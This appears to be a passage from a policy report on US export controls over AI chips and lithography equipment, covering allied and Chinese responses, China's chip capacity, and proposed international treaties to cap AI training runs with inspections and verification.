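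Hoogeveen, an opposition MP, also asked whether a servicing ban would force ASML to break its contracts, the problem Sensor faced in 1982. Sjoerdsma replied that the effects would depend on the detailed rules and any exceptions.

ASML also has revenue at stake. China provided 33% of it in 2025, and the company expected about 20% in 2026. The investment bank JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% because of the bill, Darroch reports, while IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. A Dutch lawmaker called the bill "disastrous" for ASML. That seems exaggerated, since the company had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter alone, with €5 billion of profit. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would push Chinese competitors to build their own machines faster.

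If the bill passes, the Dutch government plans to work with the EU to limit its effects, possibly through countermeasures, and to ask Washington not to enforce it, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), another Chinese state-media report relaying Reuters. Sjoerdsma told parliament that EU law has several ways to soften foreign extraterritorial rules, but would not speculate about using them (*Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, 2026). One is the blocking statute, which forbids European companies from obeying certain American sanctions. It did not work well when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, and the French oil company Total left Iran anyway because it had more to lose in the United States. ASML, which has a subsidiary in San Diego, would be in a similar position.

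None of the European speakers objects in principle to controlling these machines. In written answers, Sjoerdsma accepts the security concerns in general terms and calls the Dutch approach "surgical". In June the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains, partly to show Congress that it is a reliable partner.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan has much at stake in the bill too. Canon and Nikon make lithography machines, and Tokyo Electron sells equipment for many other stages of production. The Dutch government has discussed the bill with other countries that have this technology but will not reveal what was said, citing diplomatic confidentiality.

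South Korea has a different mix of interests. Its equipment makers could lose Chinese customers, and the December 2024 exemption did not include them. But its biggest chip companies need American permission to keep equipping their plants in China, and at the end of 2025 BIS replaced their standing authorisation with yearly approvals. Seoul therefore has good reason to protect the bill's exception for foreign-owned plants, and a public quarrel with Washington could endanger those approvals. Both countries belong to Pax Silica, so they can also raise complaints more quietly there.

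### Countries that buy the chips

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 offended some allies by ranking them. It put ten EU members in the favoured group and left out seventeen, including Poland, Austria, Portugal and Greece. Šefčovič and a fellow commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, objected on the day BIS announced the rule, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. The Polish government also protested. The ranking conflicted with the EU's single market, in which a German company can normally send a server to its Polish branch without asking permission.

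When BIS dropped the rule four months later, these governments got much of what they wanted. It is hard to say how much they influenced the decision, because Nvidia and other American companies had fought the rule too.

Singapore has taken a middle course between obeying American rules and resisting them. In February 2025 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told parliament that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but would not let companies use deception to get around them. That month, prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. Lying to a supplier is a crime under Singapore's own law, so the prosecutors did not need to accept American jurisdiction.

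Malaysia went further in July 2025, when it began requiring a permit, with 30 days' notice, for anyone exporting or transhipping American AI chips through its territory. Sixteen months later, BIS still put Malaysia on its new licensing list, along with Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The main exception in the November 2026 rule depends on where the recipient has its headquarters, rather than on whether a country has adopted matching controls, which earned South Korea an exemption in 2022.

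BIS may have had good reasons for this decision. A new permit system proves little until officials enforce it, and Malaysia's customs records still differ from China's by billions of dollars. But the decision gives other countries less incentive to write similar rules.

All five governments can still submit comments on the rule. They have less to bargain with than the Netherlands because none of them has a company like ASML, but they can decide whether to let American inspectors into local data centres.

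Some buyers could also turn to China. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei's chips, but the minister's office withdrew the remarks within about a day. Huawei had few chips to spare, but the announcement showed that turning to China had some appeal.

### Has the pressure worked?

American pressure has probably brought the controls of some allies and partners somewhat closer to Washington's. The Netherlands widened its controls in 2024 and 2025 while American officials were considering applying the FDPR to Dutch machines, and Malaysia introduced its permits while Washington was planning new limits on chips for Southeast Asia. The timing doesn't prove that pressure caused either change. Both governments also had their own reasons, and the Dutch government says it acts on its own assessment of security risks.

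The United States may gain more from threatening controls than from imposing them. While the MATCH Act has been pending, Sjoerdsma has travelled to Washington repeatedly and reported good progress in talks. If Congress imposes the controls anyway, the Dutch government will have less to gain by offering its own. ASML would probably comply, but Dutch customs officers would have little reason to help American investigators enforce a law that their ministers had called unacceptable.

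American officials have also sent mixed signals. The White House told the EU that the bill was Congress's initiative, according to a European official cited by 葉. An ally that makes a concession to the administration therefore cannot be sure Congress will accept it.

### Designing out American technology

Foreign companies can also respond by removing the American parts that bring their products under US law. European satellite makers tried this after 1999, when the United States moved commercial satellites onto its list of military goods. A single American component could then put a European satellite under American arms-export rules. The company now called Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites as free of such components, and China launched several of them. In 2013 it emerged that an American supplier had misclassified some of its parts, so the satellites had contained controlled components.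 The United States moved most commercial satellites back to the more lenient EAR in 2014, after years of complaints from American manufacturers about lost business.

A chipmaking machine would be even harder to free of American technology. ASML could perhaps replace Cymer's DUV light sources with competing ones from the Japanese company Gigaphoton. Changing a few parts like this can be enough to avoid US controls under the ordinary de minimis rule, but it wouldn't help under the Senate bill, because the machine would still contain chips from plants that use American equipment. The bill would therefore remove most of the benefit of reducing American content without eliminating it, and no leading equipment maker could eliminate it soon.

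The incentive is stronger for products that companies have not yet designed. An engineer choosing between an American laser and a similar Japanese one now has to consider what Congress might do over the machine's working life, which can be twenty years or more. Each such choice matters little, but many together would shrink the FDPR's reach.

Read literally, the Senate bill would also keep ASML's immersion machines out of China even if Chinese competitors caught up. Officials would judge whether China can make a type of machine "as of the date of the enactment", and the bill has no expiry date. The United States would then be losing Dutch goodwill over a ban that no longer slowed China's chip production, while still needing Dutch help to control the newer machines.

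## What happens when China retaliates or makes its own chips?

Washington can keep a ban on chip exports only while it is willing to accept the resulting harm. China has been increasing that harm by withholding materials that American and allied factories need, and has been making the ban less useful by building its own chips.

### China's version of the rule

China refines roughly 90% of the world's supply of rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Chipmakers depend on rare-earth magnets for the precise motors in their machines. Some sputtering targets, the blocks of material from which a machine knocks atoms loose to coat a wafer, also contain rare earths.

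On 9 October 2025 China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, claimed authority over some of these products outside China. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would require a foreign company to get a Chinese permit before sending certain magnets and targets from one foreign country to another. One test was whether Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the product's value. Another was whether the manufacturer had used Chinese technology for mining, separating or smelting rare earths, making magnets or recycling. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) calls this "foreign-direct-product–style jurisdiction".

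The notice closely resembles the American rules. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths*, a newsletter article, traces it to a power that Beijing gave itself in Article 49 of its October 2024 export control regulations, and suggests that the FDPR inspired it. According to Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025), Beijing had not previously explained how it would use that power.

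| | American rules | China's Notice 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic content that brings in a foreign-made product | More than 25% for most destinations; any amount for some products | 0.1% or more |
| Technology test | The product or its plant depends on listed American technology | The manufacturer used Chinese rare-earth technology |
| Main products | AI chips, computers containing them, chipmaking machines | Certain magnets and sputtering targets, and parts containing the magnets |
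| Firms at least half owned by listed firms | Same restrictions as their owners (suspended) | Permits refused in principle |
| Status in December 2026 | Mostly in force | Suspended |

Suppose a German company sells ASML, in the Netherlands, a $10,000 motor module for a lithography machine, and the module contains $12 worth of Chinese dysprosium, one of the listed metals. The share is 0.12%, so the German company would need Beijing's permission to ship the module to a neighbouring country. The complete machine might not need permission, because a $200 million machine would have to contain $200,000 worth of the listed Chinese materials to meet the threshold. But ASML would still need the module to build it.

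MOFCOM would in principle refuse permits for military users. It would decide case by case on permits for goods meant for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, for the machines and materials used to make those chips, or for AI research with possible military uses. That would have given Chinese officials a say over supplies for practically every plant that makes leading AI chips, including TSMC's plants in Taiwan. Each seller also had to declare the percentage of Chinese rare earths to the next buyer. A register of AI chips would need a similar paper trail.

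Beijing could copy the text easily, but nobody has tested the rule. China suspended the provisions on foreign-made goods before they were due to start on 1 December 2025. It is unclear how well Chinese officials could trace a few dollars' worth of dysprosium through a German factory. But like the Americans, they could cut off supplies to a company that ignored them.

### The Affiliates Rule and the truce

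Ten days before the Chinese notice, the United States had extended the reach of its own export rules. The Entity List had previously applied only to the organisations named on it, so a listed company could keep buying through a subsidiary until officials noticed. The Affiliates Rule (BIS, 2025), which took effect on 29 September 2025, automatically covered any company at least 50% owned by listed ones. BIS would add the stakes together, so a business owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another would face the restrictions even if American officials did not know it existed.

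The rule lasted six weeks. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, and both governments then suspended their new measures for a year. According to *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, China also agreed to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers around the world.

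On 9 November 2026 the two governments extended their suspensions to 10 January 2027 while they negotiated a longer trade deal (AsiaOne, relaying Reuters, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Unless they act again, both sets of restrictions will return, with the Chinese controls starting on 11 January (Global Trade Alert's database entry *China*). China has also suspended until 27 January a near-ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (Wang, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026).

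Rare earths probably mattered a great deal in Washington's decision to suspend the Affiliates Rule, which came about a month after the Chinese notice. But the bargain also covered tariffs and other trade disputes, so nobody can say how much of the decision was due to rare earths. The background section of BIS's extension notice doesn't settle this, because it gives the new date without any reason.

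### Companies under two laws

In April 2026 China's cabinet, the State Council, made it risky for companies to obey American rules. It issued regulations that took effect immediately and let its legal department identify a foreign measure as improper. Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026) contains the opening articles. Officials must consider whether the measure breaks international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection with the conduct it regulates, and whether the measure harms China. Once they identify a measure as improper, "no organization or individual may implement or assist in implementing" it.

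Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for an exemption. Foreign companies apparently can't, though their Chinese subsidiaries probably count as Chinese organisations. According to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*, the government can put foreigners who help carry out an improper measure on a "Malicious Entity List", freeze their assets in China and stop them trading there. A Chinese company that suffers losses can also sue in a Chinese court.

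Suppose a Malaysian operator rents a company from Shenzhen 1,000 H100s, enough to exceed the threshold in the November 2026 rule, and BIS refuses a licence. If the operator keeps the customer, it may get no more American chips. If it drops the customer, and Beijing has identified the rule as improper, the customer could sue in Shenzhen. An operator with no assets in China would probably obey BIS, because a Chinese court has little power over a data centre in Johor. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC have a harder choice, because they need American machines and have plants in China.

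Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) finds that the new regulations mostly organise and extend legal tools that Beijing has built since 2020. In May 2026 MOFCOM used those earlier laws to order Chinese citizens and companies not to comply with American sanctions on five Chinese refiners accused of handling Iranian oil. The order did not concern chips. Still, Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) advises multinationals that complying with foreign rules could now put them in conflict with Chinese ones.

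The words "assist in implementing" may cause the most trouble for a training limit. Under the January licence policy, a Chinese buyer of H200s has to describe how it screens its customers. If Beijing identified the policy as improper, an employee who answered BIS's questions could be breaking Chinese law. The Chinese government can therefore decide whether anyone in China may provide the information that Washington makes a condition of sale.

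Beijing accepts some extraterritorial rules. Article 4 of the regulations claims Chinese authority over conduct abroad with an "appropriate nexus to China", and suggests treaties or consultations where two states claim authority over the same conduct. Chinese officials might struggle to explain why $12 worth of dysprosium in a German motor is an appropriate nexus to China if American machines in a Taiwanese chip plant are not an appropriate nexus to the United States.

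### Beijing's response to the November rule

BIS released its remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, a week after the US and China extended their truce and three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). MOFCOM asked Washington to return to consultation but threatened countermeasures if "the US side insist on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

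Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the summit was friendly but did not settle the disputes over AI chips and export controls. Five days later, MOFCOM extended its suspension of the restrictions on gallium and the other materials. It could easily have reimposed them by letting the suspension lapse, but it chose not to. However, it extended the suspension by only two months, so it could still reimpose them soon.

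### What China can make

Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025 and took 41% of the domestic market, while Nvidia's share fell to 55%, according to the research firm IDC, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*.

These shares make the Chinese industry look stronger than it is, because they count slow chips and fast ones equally. They also reflect which chips companies in China are allowed to buy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compares computing power instead, using what it calls very aggressive assumptions about Huawei's production:

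| Year | Assumed Huawei output | Share of Nvidia's total computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 chips | 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million chips | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million chips | 2% |

Huawei's output is expected to double from 2026 to 2027 but halve relative to Nvidia's, because Nvidia is expected to sell many more chips, and faster ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

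The immediate shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei has relied partly on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese memory maker yet produces HBM in volume. Huawei now ships its own version but has not named the manufacturer.

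Processor dies are less scarce than memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, will have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of it for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year, but most of them would lack suitable memory. Phone makers also want some of that capacity.

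Lithography limits the quality of the dies. Because SMIC cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, it makes its best chips by passing wafers repeatedly through older immersion machines, which is slower and produces more defects. The Council on Foreign Relations describes SMIC as stuck at the 7-nanometre generation, several years behind TSMC. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but that it had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

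Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR falls somewhere between Nvidia's H100 and H200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The comparison is loose because the two Nvidia chips have the same peak speed, and the article also reports that the 950PR trails the H200 in both computing and memory. In September, Huawei moved up the training version of its next chip by three quarters but admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

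### How long American leverage lasts

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting many of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 processors and performs about 300,000 trillion operations per second, though it uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, one system would perform:

3 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7.776 million seconds ≈ 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP

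A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore take about 107 systems, or 41,000 chips. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take 11 systems, or about 4,200 chips. The smaller run would use 0.2% of the two million chips that the Council on Foreign Relations assumes for 2026, or about 2% if Huawei makes a tenth as many.

The calculation uses assumptions that favor Huawei. Epoch AI warned in an earlier analysis that many domestic chips had defects and were scattered among developers, which made large-scale training harder, though not impossible. But a government that wanted one large run could gather enough chips. The United States can no longer count on preventing a 10^25 FLOP run in China by withholding chips, and probably can't count on preventing a 10^26 FLOP run either.

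American controls will remain useful for longer as a way to keep China's total computing power well below America's. Epoch AI expects the shortage of Chinese memory to ease by 2030, but Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until then. In *The Great Decoupling*, Park cites a forecast by the investment bank Bernstein that Chinese chip supply will exceed domestic demand by 2028, but warns that memory shortages could hold Huawei back. Both forecasts could be right, because Epoch AI compares Huawei's chips with Nvidia's, while Bernstein compares Chinese supply with domestic demand.

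The offer of American chips will probably remain valuable to Beijing until about 2028, and perhaps into the early 2030s, depending mostly on how quickly Chinese companies learn to make memory. American leverage over TSMC should last longer, since TSMC would have to replace hundreds of American machines and the engineers who service them. A chipmaking breakthrough in Shenzhen would do little to change that unless China started selling complete sets of chipmaking equipment abroad.

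### Do the controls speed China up?

One view is that the controls gave Huawei the customers it needed. Once Washington cut off Nvidia's better chips, Chinese companies spent their money with Huawei and its competitors, which could invest it in the next generation of chips. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year. Its customers also have to adapt their software to Ascend chips, which removes one of the main reasons to return to Nvidia.

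The opposing view is that China would have tried to make its own chips anyway. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and in 2015 its Made in China 2025 plan called for much greater self-sufficiency, well before the American controls. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a senior official, Ding Xuexiang, now leads both the party's science commission and the group that directs research money to "bottleneck technologies". On this view, the controls have made an existing ambition more expensive to achieve, and SMIC would be further ahead if it could buy ASML's best machines.

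Both views are probably partly right. Refusing to sell finished chips gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, while refusing to sell chipmaking machines and memory makes it harder for them to supply those customers. The evidence that controls slow China down comes mostly from the limits on machines and memory. SMIC has stayed at 7 nanometres and Huawei lacks memory, despite strong demand and plenty of public money.

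Relaxing the chip controls may not undo their effect on customers. Washington opened a route for H200 sales in January 2026, but Chinese authorities have continued to push companies towards domestic suppliers. In June, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) described a market in which Nvidia was still retreating. China could always have planned to switch to domestic chips. It could equally be that a country that has lost its supply once will not risk depending on it again, in which case Washington can't reverse the effect by offering to sell.

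### A rule that Washington can trade away

The truce shows how easily the US government can suspend an export control. BIS didn't have to consult the public or ask Congress before suspending the Affiliates Rule, and it extended the suspension on the day it was due to end. This flexibility is useful in trade talks, where tariffs can return when a truce ends, but it would be dangerous in a training limit because a developer would keep any model it finished during the suspension. If Washington suspended the limit for a year, a developer could complete four 90-day runs one after another. Even the latest two-month extension would be long enough for a 10^26 FLOP run on about 47,000 H100s.

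Other governments would also have reason to doubt that the ceiling would last. Chinese officials who had seen Washington give up a security rule in exchange for minerals might expect it to do the same with a safety rule in exchange for soybean purchases. Companies could also count on this, building data centres larger than the ceiling allowed and waiting for the next summit to relax it.

The same flexibility lets Washington bargain. In 2025 it suspended a restriction and got licences for rare earths in return. It could instead ask Beijing to limit training runs and accept inspections. The chips it could offer might add substantially to China's computing power. According to TrendForce, the Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own factories could provide in a year until at least 2028 or 2029.

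Offering China chips in exchange for a limit on training could undermine the limit, however, because three million H200s could carry out about 92 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. Washington would have to insist that the chips stay at monitored sites, or offer something that can't train a model, such as giving companies on the Entity List access to ordinary software and parts.

Such a bargain could also use the truce's expiry mechanism. Paul Weiss' *White House announces one year suspension of export controls affiliates rule* explains that the American restrictions return automatically when the suspension ends unless BIS extends it. The two governments could make each extension depend on inspectors' reports, so that China would lose access to American goods if it refused inspections. China could let its mineral controls return if American developers broke the limit. Export controls that only one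 side can impose give Washington no comparable reason to keep its own developers under the limit.

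## What would a treaty do that export rules cannot?

A treaty could put American and Chinese developers under the same limit and let each government inspect the other's data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a treaty article by article. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, and think that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could kill everyone if companies build it before they know how to control it. Their draft would therefore halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. Few governments would consider anything so strict today, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist. But their draft is more detailed than any rival proposal,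 so it shows what negotiators would have to settle.

### The draft agreement

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, an amount of compute that 325 H100s could perform in 90 days. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than that. They could keep running those models, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to disclose its code and data in advance and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission.

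The treaty would require any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. In 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. BIS's remote-access threshold is about 47 times as high.

Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would update the register every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would be on site continuously, and would have the chips switched off if they could not tell what the chips were doing.

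Better algorithms would undermine the ceiling, so the draft by Scher and colleagues also restricts research. It would ban or monitor work on more efficient training and better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, about 5,000 of whom work at the top AI companies. Although American export law can stop a company from sharing controlled technology with a foreigner, it can't stop an American team from inventing a more efficient way to train.

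The research restrictions look harder to enforce now than in 2025, because interviews can uncover banned research only if people are doing it. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. The draft would let existing models keep running, partly because of a judgment in August 2025 that they could not do much to advance AI research.

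### Disputes, non-members and force

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the treaty. It would act only by consensus. Each member could also veto decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

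Under the MIRI draft, any member state could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site. If the treaty's council agreed, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. The MIRI draft instead lets China and the United States each veto inspections on their own territory. Perhaps neither would sign without that veto, but it is a serious weakness in a treaty between two governments that expect each other to cheat.

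The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If a tenth of the 1.1 million untraced Chinese-owned chips stayed undeclared, in sites of 1,000 chips each, inspectors would need more than five years to visit every site. They would also have to know where to look, and they would learn this mostly from spies and from whistleblowers, who are offered asylum under the draft.

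A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The council could then order more monitoring, make the government give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or bomb a data centre to stop the development of superintelligence, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

The provision on force applies to countries that never joined, which would also lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. For them, the treaty would be at least as extraterritorial as the FDPR and far more dangerous. An air strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed non-member could start a war, whatever the members had promised one another.

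### How other proposals differ

Other proposals would enforce a limit with different tools, as Koopmanschap and Barten show in their comparison of eight. Only the MIRI draft calls for gathering chips into monitored buildings.

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would rely more on the hardware. Developers would prove cryptographically what they had trained, and chips would be limited in how fast they could exchange data. His proposal has no on-site inspectors, which should make it easier for governments to accept, but governments would have to trust the chips. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, and his co-authors would license developers and send inspectors to data centres. An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, as the MIRI text does.

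Al Ramiah and colleagues would build the ceiling into the chips, which would not run past a set number of operations. They suggest that an expert panel could lower the ceiling when a new model uses less compute to match the best earlier one on a broad set of tests. They would not use the tests themselves as the ceiling, because a test cannot reveal a danger that nobody has thought of.

In the comparison, neither Aguirre's proposal nor Al Ramiah and colleagues' includes a measure for finding hidden data centres. This is a large gap, because Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first measure to become unworkable as the ceiling falls.

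### What consent has bought

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten ways of catching violations into three groups by what they require. Satellites and other intelligence need little or no help from the suspected country, inspections need its permission, and the third group needs rules about the chips. A state acting alone has its own intelligence and whatever access it can obtain as a condition of a licence, while arms control treaties have secured much more access.

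A treaty can give each country the right to inspect the other's sites, which export rules cannot do. In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. For thirteen years, Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of a former missile plant in Utah, and American inspectors could watch those of a plant at Votkinsk, in Russia. Both sides could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a missile and X-ray some of them, but could not go inside the plant. Washington accepted the Soviet inspectors because it got the same right in return.

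Nuclear safeguards cover many more sites. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they are not diverting nuclear material. According to Scher and colleagues, the agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with about 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. It also inspects Taiwan, which is not a party to the treaty, through a three-way agreement with the United States. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for TSMC, since Beijing would object to Taiwan signing a treaty as a state.

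IAEA inspectors also work with Chinese nuclear authorities. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how an AI treaty might fail in China, describes this arrangement and suggests it as a precedent. The precedent is limited because the NPT does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards, and China chose which plants to offer for inspection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better example of a treaty that limits powerful countries. It bans the weapons for every member, and international inspectors watched the two largest owners destroy their declared stockpiles. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline. A ceiling on training would also need to bind the countries with the most chips, because they could do the most dangerous training.

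An international inspectorate can also contradict a powerful government. In March 2003 the IAEA's director told the UN Security Council that documents supporting an American claim about Iraqi uranium purchases were not authentic. The United States still invaded Iraq less than two weeks later, but other governments no longer had to rely on the American account. If BIS accused a Malaysian data centre of a forbidden training run today, other governments would have no international inspectorate to check the claim.

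### Where inspections failed

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 the IAEA analysed samples from its nuclear plants and found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The next year the agency demanded access to two suspicious sites, and North Korea refused. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The inspectors had done their job, but nobody could make North Korea comply. The inspectors also had an advantage that AI inspectors would lack. Chemists can find traces of plutonium production years later, but a chip contains no record of the model it trained last year unless someone has built in a way to make one.

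Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using sarin and chlorine as weapons. The treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild penalty for chemical attacks.

Powerful members have also weakened the rules that apply to them. When Congress put the chemical weapons treaty into American law in 1998, it let the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds. Nobody tested that power, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. A request might have embarrassed the accuser if inspectors found nothing, and it might have prompted a request in return. A right to inspect a secret data centre could go unused for the same reasons.

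*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that, with preparation, AI verification should be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. That preparation means developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and setting up a partial inspection system that governments could expand quickly once they wanted to.

### What Chinese and Western researchers agree on

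American, British and Chinese researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper on this preparation, on 24 November 2026. The paper draws on past cooperation between the US and China and examines how a broad goal can become a claim that somebody could check. "We train safely", for instance, would need to become something like "No run at this site exceeded 10^25 FLOP between January and March."

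They discuss three approaches to verification, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and treat them as complementary. An inspector's visit would presumably count as oversight, a cryptographic record of a training run as proof, and a monitoring device in the data centre as infrastructure. They also consider how the two countries could develop the tools together, which could matter as much as the choice of method.

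Shih and colleagues describe verification mechanisms of varying maturity and want more research, testing and talks with officials and companies before anyone settles on an arrangement. They present verification as a way to support shared safety commitments, but the Chinese and American governments have made no commitment on the size of training runs. The paper is still useful evidence that Chinese and American experts can agree on how to frame the problem.

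### Where diplomacy stands

Presidents Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026, and AI came up each time. Their May summit in Beijing led to a government dialogue on AI safety. China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* later noted that the United States had issued no matching statement.

Trump and Xi met for three days in Washington in September. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, but *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs (Wu, 2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but they have not agreed on a limit for it.

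Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between the two countries, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it concerns how armed forces use AI, so a company could train a model of any size without breaking it. The same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the leaders held opposing positions on wider rules.

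Other governments have tried to move faster. On 9 November France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories promised to warn one another about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that they set no common risk limits, and that neither the United States nor China signed. Al Jazeera reported that two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

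None of these steps limits training. They resemble the opening stages of the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, in which the two powers would start with joint declarations and secure lines of communication. Governments would then notify each other before large training runs, which would be a useful test of whether the new dialogue can lead to action.

### Treaty and export rule compared

The table sets the current American rules beside a treaty like the MIRI draft, assuming that the United States and China both join.

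| | American export rules | Treaty on the MIRI model |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days to months | Probably years |
| Coverage | Mostly chips with an American link, outside the United States | Every larger cluster in a member state |
| Limits on the leading states | China only | Both |
| Inspection rights | Where a licence or the host allows | All declared sites; others if both powers agree |
| Evidence shared | BIS decides | Both powers see everything |
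| Response to cheating | Fines and loss of supplies | Sanctions, possibly force |
| Durability | Washington can suspend them at once | A year's notice to leave |
| Cost to allies | Lost sales, no vote | Limits on their own developers, almost no vote |

Export rules can take effect faster than treaties. BIS put its remote-access rule into force three days after releasing it. Negotiators spent more than a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect four years after it was signed in 1993. The 1987 missile treaty took effect six months after it was signed, but talks had begun in 1981.

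The treaty would cover the data centres in Texas and the chips that Huawei makes, both of which the American export rules miss. Its main advantage is that it would bind the United States and China, which do most of the frontier training, but it would lose that advantage if either refused to sign. A treaty among only the other countries would leave out most of the world's AI chips.

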